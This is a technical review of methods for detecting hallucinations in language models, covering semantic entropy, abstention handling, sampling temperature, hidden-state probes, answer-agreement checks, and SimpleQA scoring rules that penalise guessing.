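They tested this on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Of the 150 claims, 45 were false. The method detected the false claims better than an adapted version of P(True) or simply asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better only after the 20% of claims that looked most suspect had been discarded. The weakest step was writing the questions, which sometimes missed the point of the claim.

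### Where the abstentions go

An abstention is also a reply with a meaning, so by default it forms a group like any other. The total entropy then has two parts. If the model abstains with probability a, then

SE = h(a) + (1 − a) × (entropy among the answers)

where h(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a) is the entropy of the choice between abstaining and answering. In the invented case, the choice contributes 0.61 nats. The ten equally likely answers have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, which counts only for the 70% of draws that produce an answer. The total is 0.61 + 0.7 × 2.30 = 2.22.

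The table applies the formula to six invented distributions.

| Replies at temperature 1 | From abstaining or answering | From disagreement among answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always an abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstention 0.30, one answer 0.70 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Abstention 0.90, ten answers 0.01 each | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Abstention 0.30, ten answers 0.07 each | 0.61 | 1.61 | 2.22 |
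| No abstentions, ten answers 0.10 each | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

A model that always abstains has the same semantic entropy as one that always gives the same answer, even if the second model is well informed. The fourth and fifth rows show a related problem. In both, the model's answers are spread evenly over ten candidates, so it knows equally little about which is correct. Yet raising the abstention probability from 0.30 to 0.90 cuts the entropy by three quarters. Training a model to abstain more can therefore lower its semantic entropy without changing what it knows.

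These figures assume that all abstentions end up in one group, which two-way entailment doesn't guarantee. Neither "I don't know" nor "There is no record of that" entails the other, because the first is about the speaker and the second is about the world. If the three abstentions in the earlier ten draws had each formed their own group, the estimate would have risen from 1.70 to 2.03 nats. If a model abstained in all ten draws and the program put each abstention in its own group, the model would get the maximum score instead of zero.

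Farquhar and colleagues report that LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral rarely declined to answer, so they mostly didn't have to handle abstentions. GPT-4 often declined in the biography experiment, so they set the entropy to its maximum if more than half of the answers to a question contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear". This makes frequent abstention a sign of uncertainty, whereas the formula alone would give ten identical abstentions an entropy of zero. An isolated abstention doesn't trigger the rule and still counts as one more answer. The list of phrases would also miss a plain "I don't know".

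In the main experiments, GPT-4 graded the reply at temperature 0.1 only on whether it meant the same as the reference answer. An abstention doesn't, so it would have counted as an error. For a model that abstains consistently, this would make semantic entropy look worse at detecting errors than it is. Suppose that it detects ordinary errors with an AUROC of 0.80, and that a fifth of the recorded errors are questions on which the model always abstains in the same way. Semantic entropy is zero on those questions, so they can at best tie with right answers, and the overall AUROC can't exceed 0.74. The effect was probably small with the models of 2023, but it could be large for models that abstain on a third or more of questions, as several did in the Arctic science test.

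Later papers have treated abstentions differently. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) gave abstentions and hallucinations the same label, because the aim was to find a correct answer whenever the model could produce one. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 16 detectors, labelled each reply as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and then left the abstentions out of the scoring.

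In the invented case, greedy decoding produces an abstention, even though 70% of the answers sampled at temperature 1 are fabrications. Suresh and colleagues would label that abstention a hallucination, and Li and colleagues would drop it from their test. In one of Pawar and colleagues' datasets, an abstention can be the right answer, because one question in every set of five has no answer in the document supplied and the expected reply is "Not provided in context."

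A low score for consistent abstention is right if the score is meant to detect fabrications, since the model has invented nothing, but wrong if it is meant to measure what the model doesn't know. Reporting the abstention rate and the entropy among the answers separately would serve both purposes. In the hypothetical example, the abstention rate would be 0.30 and the entropy 2.30 nats. However, a model that abstains with probability 0.90 gives only one answer in ten samples on average, so measuring the disagreement among its answers would take many more samples.

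Suresh and colleagues also give some evidence that abstentions appear in samples when the greedy reply is an answer. To check that the replies they labeled hallucinations weren't mostly abstentions, they counted replies containing phrases such as "don't know" or "cannot". On the two sets of factual questions, sampled replies contained these phrases more often than greedy ones in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For Vicuna 7B on Google search questions, the rate was 1.4% under greedy decoding and 10.0% at temperature 1. Sampling would produce this pattern if answering were the most likely reply and abstaining a less likely one. But the phrase count is unreliable. It included an answer about Puff Daddy's song "Can't Hold Me Down", and sampled replies may contain such words more often for unrelated reasons.

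### Choosing a temperature

Semantic entropy depends on the temperature as well as the network. The table compares the invented case with a second invented case, in which the model has learned the answer. At temperature 1, this second model gives the right answer with probability 0.90 and each of ten wrong answers with probability 0.01. The entropies are calculated from the full distributions, in nats.

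| Temperature | Model without the answer | Model with the answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 0.01 | 1.45 |
| 0.7 | 1.97 | 0.12 | 1.85 |
| 1.0 | 2.22 | 0.56 | 1.67 |
| 2.0 | 2.37 | 1.87 | 0.49 |

At temperature 0.3, the model without the answer would abstain on all ten draws in about 47% of trials, giving an estimated entropy of zero. At 2.0, the model that has learned the answer looks almost as uncertain as the one that hasn't. The difference in entropy between the two models is largest at some temperature in between, but that temperature depends on their answer distributions, so no single setting is best for every model and question.

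Farquhar and colleagues didn't find their method particularly sensitive to how they sampled. But *HACK* (2025) suggests that temperature can matter, since it found more low-entropy hallucinations in Mistral models at temperature 0.5 than at 1. When all the samples fall into one group, the entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can't be used to detect errors. *Semantic Energy* (2025) confirms that the AUROC on such questions is exactly 0.5.

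Pawar and colleagues tested five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures didn't consistently improve detection, though they generally reduced the share of questions whose samples formed a single group.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, that share fell from 89% to 79%. The AUROC of a classifier combining semantic entropy with token probabilities rose from 0.634 at temperature 0.5 to 0.706 at 1.2. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, the AUROC of the same kind of classifier fell from 0.700 to 0.461, perhaps partly because many of the questions have several right answers, so different answers needn't mean that the model is guessing. For example, the number of jurors in a criminal trial can be 6, 7, 12 or 15, depending on the jurisdiction. Each dataset had only about 200 questions, so some of these changes may be noise.

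Semantic entropy on its own did poorly in this study, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62 across seven datasets when tested on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at temperature 1. This isn't a clean test of the original method, because Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) instead of by entailment. Two answers that differ only in a year or a digit can have very similar embeddings, so this approach could hide the disagreements that matter. Several of their datasets also supplied a source text, whereas Farquhar and colleagues had left source texts out.

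In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to the original design, drawing ten samples at temperature 1 and grouping them by entailment. They tested four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Average AUROC was 0.826 on trivia questions, 0.760 on biomedical questions and 0.702 on harder medical exam questions. The method still works on some recent small models, but these results don't show how well it works on the largest ones. Training may also reduce the variation that the method depends on. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that models trained to follow instructions can give answers with similar meanings even when they are uncertain.

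### Predicting the spread before the first word

Sampling ten answers to each question takes much more compute than sampling one. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by using probes to read the model's hidden states. A hidden state is the vector of numbers inside the network at a given layer and token position, and a probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from it.

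The researchers first computed semantic entropy in the usual way for many questions. They then split the scores into a high and a low group, choosing the cut-off that made the scores within each group as similar as possible, and trained a linear probe to predict a question's group from one hidden state. Training needs no correct answers because the labels come entirely from the model's own samples. Once trained, the probe needs no extra samples.

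The probe was tested at two positions, near the end of a finished answer and at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Near the end of the answer, it separated high from low entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. It did only slightly worse at the last prompt token, so information about how much the answers will vary is available before the model starts to answer.

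That is less surprising when the answers are short. In the invented case, every reply is a single token, so the last layer's hidden state before the reply determines all eleven probabilities and therefore the entropy. Real answers of a word or two are close to this, and the only surprise is that a linear probe can recover the entropy.

Sentence-length answers are a harder test for the probes because they often start with words that reveal little about the fact that follows. The probes still worked on answers of about 100 characters from Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, and often worked best in the middle layers. This is better evidence that the network contains information about the spread of possible answers, beyond the probabilities of the next word.

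The probe might instead be detecting the type of question. Kossen and colleagues found that probes on Llama-2-7B did very well on the biomedical questions even in early layers, probably because many of those questions ask for a yes or no. Such questions allow few different answers, so recognising them is enough to predict low entropy. The same could happen with obscure subjects or requests for exact dates. A useful control would be to predict one model's entropy from another model's hidden states. If that worked equally well, the probe would mostly be detecting properties of the question.

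To rule out such shortcuts, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although it had never been trained on prompts with passages. Since the questions were the same, the probe can't have been responding to them alone. But this test used the hidden state near the end of the answer, so it is weaker evidence of what the network represents before it starts answering.

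A probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt can't predict whether the model will abstain on a particular draw, because that state is the same before every draw, apart from rounding differences. The probe's training labels also give a question on which the model always abstains the same "low entropy" label as one it always answers correctly.

Later tests of the probes have had mixed results. Phillips and colleagues trained the probes at the end of the prompt and compared them with probes trained at the same position to predict whether the answer would be correct. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers across their four models.

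| Method | Trivia | Biomedical | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy from ten samples | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 |
| Correctness probe | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |

The semantic entropy probe captured only part of what sampling reveals. For the Qwen model on trivia, the correctness probe scored 0.888, and semantic entropy from ten samples scored 0.844. The correctness probe also gave different scores to many questions on which the samples all agreed. In that model, the hidden state before the answer apparently contained information about likely errors that didn't show up as variation between samples. Some of the correctness probe's performance may come from recognising difficult topics, and each test set had only about 150 questions.

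Researchers disagree about which of the two kinds of probe transfers better to new subjects. Kossen and colleagues found that semantic entropy probes beat correctness probes by 8 to 11 AUROC points on unfamiliar tasks with three small models. They suggest that correctness is harder to read from hidden states because, unlike the model's uncertainty, it also depends on facts outside the model.

Suresh and colleagues found the reverse. They trained detectors on one of five datasets and tested them on another, in 20 combinations. Their own detector, which reads all of a network's layers, scored 15% to 45% higher than semantic entropy probes, depending on the model, but only 1% to 6% higher than ordinary correctness probes on the last layer. If the new detector's AUROC was about 0.72, a 45% gap would put the entropy probes at about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

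The choice of datasets may explain some of the disagreement. Three of Suresh and colleagues' five datasets each cover a single type of fact, such as athletes' dates of birth. If a model's answers have about the same entropy for nearly every date in such a set, a probe has little variation to learn from, and what it does learn may not apply to films or cities.

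## Asking twice and abstaining on disagreement: the SimpleQA experiment

Semantic entropy needs about ten samples per question and a second model to group them by meaning. A check that needs less compute has the model answer twice and abstain unless the two answers agree. Kalai and colleagues tried it on four leading models in their 2026 *Nature* article on accuracy-based scoring.

### From voting to abstaining

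Researchers first asked models the same question repeatedly to get more answers right. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models reason through each problem 40 times and kept the most common final answer. With Google's PaLM, this raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. The idea is that correct attempts, even when they reason differently, tend to agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones do. Accuracy was also highly correlated with the share of attempts that gave the most common answer, so Wang and colleagues suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model doesn't know.

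*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applied the idea to longer text. GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then 20 more versions of each at temperature 1. In the most accurate variant, another language model checked whether each of the 20 versions supported each sentence of the original. The method flagged sentences with little support as likely fabrications.

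Human annotators had marked 73% of the sentences as at least partly wrong, so a random ranking would score about 73% on the study's main measure of precision. SelfCheckGPT scored 93%, and the best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 88%. Four extra versions worked almost as well as 20. A version containing only "I don't know" would support none of the original's sentences, so it would count against all of them.

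*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, the OpenAI test that Kalai and colleagues later used. It has 4,326 short questions with a single answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's models was wrong, which makes the set hard. A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

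Wei and colleagues also asked models the same question 100 times at temperature 1 to see whether the frequency of the most common answer matched its accuracy. Accuracy rose with frequency in every model. For o1-preview the two were roughly equal, so an answer that came up in 60 of 100 draws was right about 60% of the time. Because the prompt asked for a "best guess", the results provide little evidence of how often the models would have abstained. The researchers also matched answers by their exact text, which would understate the frequency whenever a model worded the same answer differently.

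Voting is a way to choose among answers, and abstaining on disagreement is a way to decide whether to answer. In the ten draws listed earlier for the invented case, abstention was the most common reply. If abstentions can win the vote, the system abstains. If the program discards them as failed attempts, D and A tie with two votes each, and either choice is a fabrication. More draws wouldn't help, because the model never gives the right answer.

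The two ideas can also be combined. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) did so in a comparison method that drew seven answers and abstained unless at least four agreed.

### The two-answer check

In the *Nature* experiment, a model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, the system gives the answer; otherwise, it abstains. Kalai and colleagues tested this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

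The invented case shows why two draws can remove most fabrications. The chance that both draws give answer A is 0.07 × 0.07, or 0.49%, and there are ten such answers, so the two draws give the same wrong answer 4.9% of the time. Both abstain 9% of the time, one abstains and the other answers 42% of the time, and they give two different wrong answers 44.1% of the time. Fabrications therefore fall from 70% of replies to 4.9%, and abstentions rise from 30% to 95.1%, with no change to the network.

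The table compares this check with the four-of-seven rule on four invented distributions. The figures are calculated assuming that the judge makes no mistakes. The system abstains in all remaining cases.

| Replies at temperature 1 | One draw | Two draws must agree | Four of seven must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention 0.30, ten wrong answers 0.07 each | 70% wrong | 4.9% wrong | 0.7% wrong |
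| One wrong answer 0.90, abstention 0.10 | 90% wrong | 81% wrong | 99.7% wrong |
| Right answer 0.90, abstention 0.10 | 90% right | 81% right | 99.7% right |
| Right answer 0.50, ten wrong answers 0.05 each | 50% right, 50% wrong | 25% right, 2.5% wrong | 50% right, 0.2% wrong |

The second and third rows have the same numbers because agreement shows only that an answer is stable. A model that gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time still passes the two-answer check 81% of the time and almost always passes the four-of-seven rule.

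The last row shows that, with only two draws, the check removes nearly all the wrong answers but also half of the right ones. Compared with giving the first answer, a second draw can turn an answer into an abstention but can't turn an abstention or a wrong answer into a right one. Accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) can therefore only fall or stay the same. The two-answer check would never raise a model's position on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy, however many fabrications it removed.

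If the judge treated one in twenty pairs of different wrong answers as matching, fabrications in the invented case would rise from 4.9% to 7.1%. An overly strict judge would discard right answers that differ only in detail, as the entailment test did with "1998" and "1 October 1998". Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the benchmark's questions have problems such as ambiguous wording or conflicting sources, so some of the matching answers marked wrong may not be errors.

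### Why models guess

The first stage of training makes some errors hard to avoid. Kalai and colleagues analyse facts that follow no pattern, like the birthday in their example. They show that after this stage, a model's error rate on these facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

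The bound depends on the number of facts that appear only once in the training data because that number can be used to estimate how many facts the model has never seen, even though a model can memorise a fact from a single mention. The method goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose 200 of 1,000 statements about birthdays concern people who are mentioned only once. The chance that another statement from the same source would concern a new person is then about 200 in 1,000. The model has no information about that person's birthday, so a guessed date is almost certain to be wrong.

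The bound includes small corrections and assumes that the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated, as they tend to be when a model has learned only to imitate text. A model can still avoid fabricating by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that some fabrication persists after later training, partly because most tests give no credit for abstaining. Since a guess might earn a point, a developer who tunes a model to do well on such tests will tend to end up with one that guesses.

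They illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older model has higher accuracy despite making almost three times as many errors. Deducting just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put the newer model ahead.

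SimpleQA reports abstentions separately, but its headline score also rewards some guessing. The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly:

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

where c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect answers and n the number not attempted. Wei and colleagues point out that guessing raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure. The formula in fact sets an even lower bar, since one more guess helps whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current score. GPT-4o scored 38.4%, so it would have gained from any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right.

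### When an answer is worth giving

A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive to guess, and its size determines how confident a model should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, for some threshold t between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

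This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds t and abstain otherwise. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0 there is no penalty, so any guess is worth making, as in accuracy-only tests. The *Nature* article states the rule in another form, with 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, which also favours answering only when p exceeds t.

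The table applies two of these penalties to published SimpleQA results, with scores in points per 100 questions. Nobody told the models about a penalty, so the scores show how much the grading rule matters, not how the models would have behaved under it.

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | −5 | −102 |
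| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | −23 | −144 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | −7 | −79 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | −4 | −56 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | −15 | −54 |

At t = 0.75, Claude 3 Haiku ranks first of the six models, even though it is the least accurate. It ranks first because it abstained often, not because it abstained on the right questions, and it was right on only 21% of the questions it attempted. All six models score below zero, which is what a program that always abstained would score.

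The two-answer check has no threshold to set. If the first draw produces an answer that the model gives with probability f, the second draw matches it with probability f. The check therefore keeps an answer with f = 0.5 half the time and one with f = 0.9 nine times out of ten. To apply a threshold of t = 0.9, one could instead draw 100 answers and give the most common one only if it came up more than 90 times. This works if an answer's frequency matches its accuracy, as it roughly did for o1-preview.

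When wrong answers are penalized, the check can be worthwhile even if it greatly lowers accuracy. In the last row of the earlier table, the model is right half the time, so single draws score 50 − 50 = 0 at t = 0.5. The check halves accuracy to 25% but scores 25 − 2.5 = 22.5.

### Telling the model how it will be scored

A simpler approach is to put the scoring rule in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the four models in the *Nature* article abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still answered too often and scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Under this scoring rule, that means less than 75% and 90% of their answers, respectively, were correct.

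Moon ran a closer test on 12 saved versions of small open models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters and came from four families. Each version answered 500 short factual questions under greedy decoding. Some prompts included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives average abstention rates.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
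| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

On average, stating a rule made the models abstain more, but the threshold in the rule made almost no difference. Without the extra line, a stricter threshold led to slightly less abstention. The models also differed widely. Without the line, the final version of OLMo 3 abstained on 70% of questions at t = 0.75, and the final version of Tulu 3 on 4%.

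The flat second row might be a ceiling effect, since the abstention rate with the "I abstain" line was already above 90%. But raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 also had little effect in four other models, adding at most 3.4 percentage points to abstention rates that stayed between 38% and 66% with the line.

Moon found a more basic inconsistency on individual questions. A model that applies the rule to a fixed level of confidence would never abstain at one threshold and then answer the same question at a stricter one. Without the extra line, the models did this on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one version did it on 40%. The replies were greedy, so ordinary sampling can't explain the reversals, though rounding could account for a few. The stated threshold might also have changed the models' confidence.

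One possible explanation is that the models have no reliable estimate of how likely their answers are to be correct. Moon tested this by showing a model its own answer, telling it the probability that the answer was correct, and asking whether to give it or abstain. The average score was 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. The result is clearest for OLMo 3, which largely accepted the stated probabilities. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own assessment of the answer as to the stated probabilities, so the test doesn't cleanly separate a poor estimate from a failure to apply the threshold.

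Applying the threshold outside the model worked better in some conditions. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert its response into a realistic probability, and gave the answer only if that probability exceeded t. At t = 0.5, this method answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. With the "I abstain" line, the same models answered only 7%, so they were abstaining on many questions where an answer was justified. But the conversion didn't always carry over to new questions. When it was calibrated on trivia and applied to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the method did worse at t = 0.75 than always abstaining.

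Like the earlier experiments with an "Unknown" option, these results suggest that, at least in small models, abstention can depend more on the prompt's wording than on whether the model's confidence meets a standard. The two-answer check avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the model to abstain, but it works only if the model's answers vary when it lacks the information.

### Answer instability

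A recent version of the check needs only the text of a model's replies, so it works with commercial models that hide their token probabilities. Arana, Carandang and colleagues presented it in *When Models Hesitate* (2026) at a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They drew five replies per prompt at temperature 0.7, took the majority answer and calculated the entropy of the five answers. They ran 130 prompts on each of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for 520 prompt-model pairs in total.

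All five answers agreed in 421 of the 520 cases, and the majority answer was right in 90.5% of these. In the other 99 cases, it was right 38.4% of the time. Abstaining on any disagreement would have removed 61 of the 101 errors, along with 38 of the 419 right answers. If all one knows is whether all five answers agreed, abstaining on disagreement is a sensible rule for any confidence threshold t between about 0.38 and 0.90.

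The evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.68 on school mathematics, 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.96 on following instructions such as writing a sentence without digits. On the instruction task, the recorded "answer" was whether the reply obeyed the instruction, so the uncertainty score came from the same pass-or-fail check that decided whether the reply was correct. Anyone with such a checker can return a reply that passes without measuring uncertainty.

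Arana and colleagues also report that instability performs about as well as semantic entropy. However, they computed semantic entropy by grouping answers by exact match, which they acknowledge makes the two measures equivalent on these tasks. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether free-form answers need to be grouped by meaning.

They also asked the model to reason step by step when its answers disagreed. Reported accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%, and to 100% when they did this for every prompt. Those figures are exactly what would result if the second attempt were right every time, even for GPT-4o-mini on multiple-choice questions, where it had scored 60%. That is hard to believe, so these results deserve little weight. The study also can't show how often the models themselves would abstain, because it recorded only numbers, option letters and whether a reply followed its instruction.

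In the 40 stable errors, all five draws gave the same wrong answer or broke the same instruction. More draws would probably have exposed some of them, since an answer with a probability of 0.90 comes up five times in a row 59% of the time. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found similar errors on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where 100 of the 746 votes that were unanimous from the start (13%) were wrong.

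## Fabrications that recur on every draw

The open model Qwen3-8B answers "France" when asked which country the Battle of Waterloo took place in, with an average probability of 0.989 per token. The right answer is Belgium. Almost every draw would repeat the mistake, so it would usually pass the two-answer check, and the semantic entropy of the answers would be close to zero. Farquhar and colleagues would call it a consistent error rather than a confabulation.

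Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) give this example in *The Alignment Paradox* and argue that such errors become far more common during the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### Confident errors before and after tuning

They compared five open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters before this later training (the base version) and after it (the tuned version). Each version answered 22,267 short factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA under greedy decoding. They measured an answer's confidence as the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities and counted 0.95 or more as high. Two annotators checked 500 of the high-confidence errors and confirmed that 98.6% were wrong.

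The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Increase | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14 times | 4% to 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35 times | 3% to 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 16 times | 3% to 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 10 times | 3% to 11% |
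| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20 times | 4% to 23% |

Tuning made the models more confident in general, so confident right answers also became more common. But the last column shows that high confidence became a worse guide to accuracy.

The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because another table in the same paper gives different figures for Mistral 7B, with confident errors rising from 63 to 1,630. Tuning also lowers that model's accuracy in one table but raises it in the other. However, both tables show confident errors rising at least tenfold for every model they include.

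Some of the increase comes from the chat format. When Huang and colleagues removed that format, the increase shrank by about half in Mistral 7B, two thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama 3 8B. They still attribute most of the effect to the changed weights, but these figures are weak support for that. The comparison is also inexact, because the base models' prompt included an instruction and two solved examples that the tuned models' plain prompt lacked.

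Better evidence that training matters comes from Tülu 3, a tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published a copy of the model from each training stage. The base model made 63 confident errors. The count rose to 258 after training on example conversations, 621 after training on preferences between replies, and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The answers stayed about three tokens long, so changes in length don't explain the rise.

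### Ten more draws

To test whether the confident errors were flukes, Huang and colleagues drew ten more replies to each question at temperature 0.7. They report that 68.4% of the errors recurred, which matches their result for Mistral 7B. The figure for Qwen3-8B was 72.3%. Recurrence in Mistral fell from 94% at temperature 0.2 to 44% at temperature 1. The right answer rarely replaced the error, appearing in about 7% of Mistral's draws at temperature 0.7 and 12% at temperature 1.

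The paper describes these percentages both as shares of errors and as shares of individual draws, so it is unclear which they are. A four-token answer that just meets the 0.95 threshold on each token has a total probability of 0.95⁴, or 0.81, so it should appear in at least 81% of draws at temperature 1. The reported 44% is much too low to be a share of draws. It makes more sense as the share of errors that came up in all ten draws, because a reply with probability 0.92 does so 43% of the time. However, the answers reported for the same draws vary too much for that interpretation.

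Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on tuned ones. They don't say which questions these scores cover. If the scores cover all the questions, the 0.51 conflicts with Farquhar and colleagues' earlier results, in which semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across six models, all of them tuned.

If the 0.51 covers only confident answers, a low score is almost inevitable, because the draws mostly agree on those questions whether the answer is right or wrong. That reading seems more likely, because a related measure, agreement among ten draws, scored 0.535 and 0.516 on sets of 500 right and 500 wrong confident answers. The base models made too few confident errors for a test of that size, so their 0.78 may cover a broader set of questions. In that case, the drop to 0.51 partly reflects the change of questions.

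Even the two agreement scores are doubtful. According to the same table, agreement caught 95% of Mistral's errors while flagging only 8.2% of its right answers. A detector with those rates would have an AUROC of at least 0.87 (0.95 × 0.918). The study therefore doesn't establish that tuning makes semantic entropy useless in general.

### Score margins in the last layers

Huang and colleagues used the *logit lens* to see where the confidence arises. This technique converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer to token scores as if the network ended there. They tracked the margin between the two highest scores at each layer.

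In the 32-layer Mistral 7B, the margin stayed at or below 0.3 through layer 26 and then passed 4 within three layers. A margin of 4 makes the top token about 55 (e⁴) times as likely as the runner-up. In the Waterloo example, the right answer ranked second at layer 16 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers but dropped to 18th by the second-to-last layer.

Confident right answers followed almost the same path, so the researchers concluded that these errors give "no early warning signal". They had selected both groups for a final confidence of at least 0.95, so the similarity at the end is unsurprising, and the similarity in the earlier layers is more informative. Even there, the match wasn't perfect. In Mistral, the final token became the top prediction and stayed there from layer 28.4 on average for errors and from layer 27.3 for right answers.

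Huang and colleagues blame the widening on preference training, in particular a method called direct preference optimization. It shows the model pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Let Δ be how much more the training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply than that of the rejected one. The loss and its slope are

L = −ln σ(βΔ)

dL/dΔ = −β σ(−βΔ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a positive constant. The slope is negative at every finite Δ, so a wider gap always lowers the loss, however wide the gap already is.

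This makes runaway margins possible, but it doesn't show that they cause the factual errors. The slope approaches zero as the gap grows, and Δ compares two whole replies from the training data, not two candidate answers to a new question. In Tülu 3, confident errors had also quadrupled before preference training began. As a test, the researchers capped the gap, which cut Mistral's confident errors by 35% after eight passes through the training data, but by only 2.4% after one.

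### What hidden states still reveal

The logit lens shows only which tokens a hidden state favours, whereas a probe can use any information in it. Huang and colleagues trained probes on 4,000 confident answers, half of them wrong, from three versions of Mistral 7B. The probes separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.73 to 0.74 at layer 8, a quarter of the way through the network, and 0.80 to 0.82 at layer 31.

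There was an early warning signal, but it was not in the score margins. As with the semantic entropy probes, some of the signal may come from recognising obscure subjects.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a stronger signal on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. They gave 11 models each question with a ready-made answer, then trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, although an appendix gives 0.77 to 0.92. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 in the same appendix. The entropy itself averaged only 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, so the models' draws rarely disagreed in either case.

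However, the probe classified answers that somebody else had written, while semantic entropy measures variation in the model's own replies. A model could represent "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false when it processes the sentence and still produce that sentence when a user asks for the country's capital.

The probes' advantage also depends on the kind of question. On TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues' hidden-state method scored 0.93 for Qwen2-7B, while asking the model whether its answer was correct scored 0.48. On three sets of more ordinary questions, the two approaches were about equal, with the hidden-state method scoring 0.91 to 0.97 and asking the model scoring 0.93 to 0.95. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA did poorly on other datasets, averaging 0.39 to 0.66 depending on the model. Training on several datasets raised the average to 0.73 to 0.91 for the tuned models.

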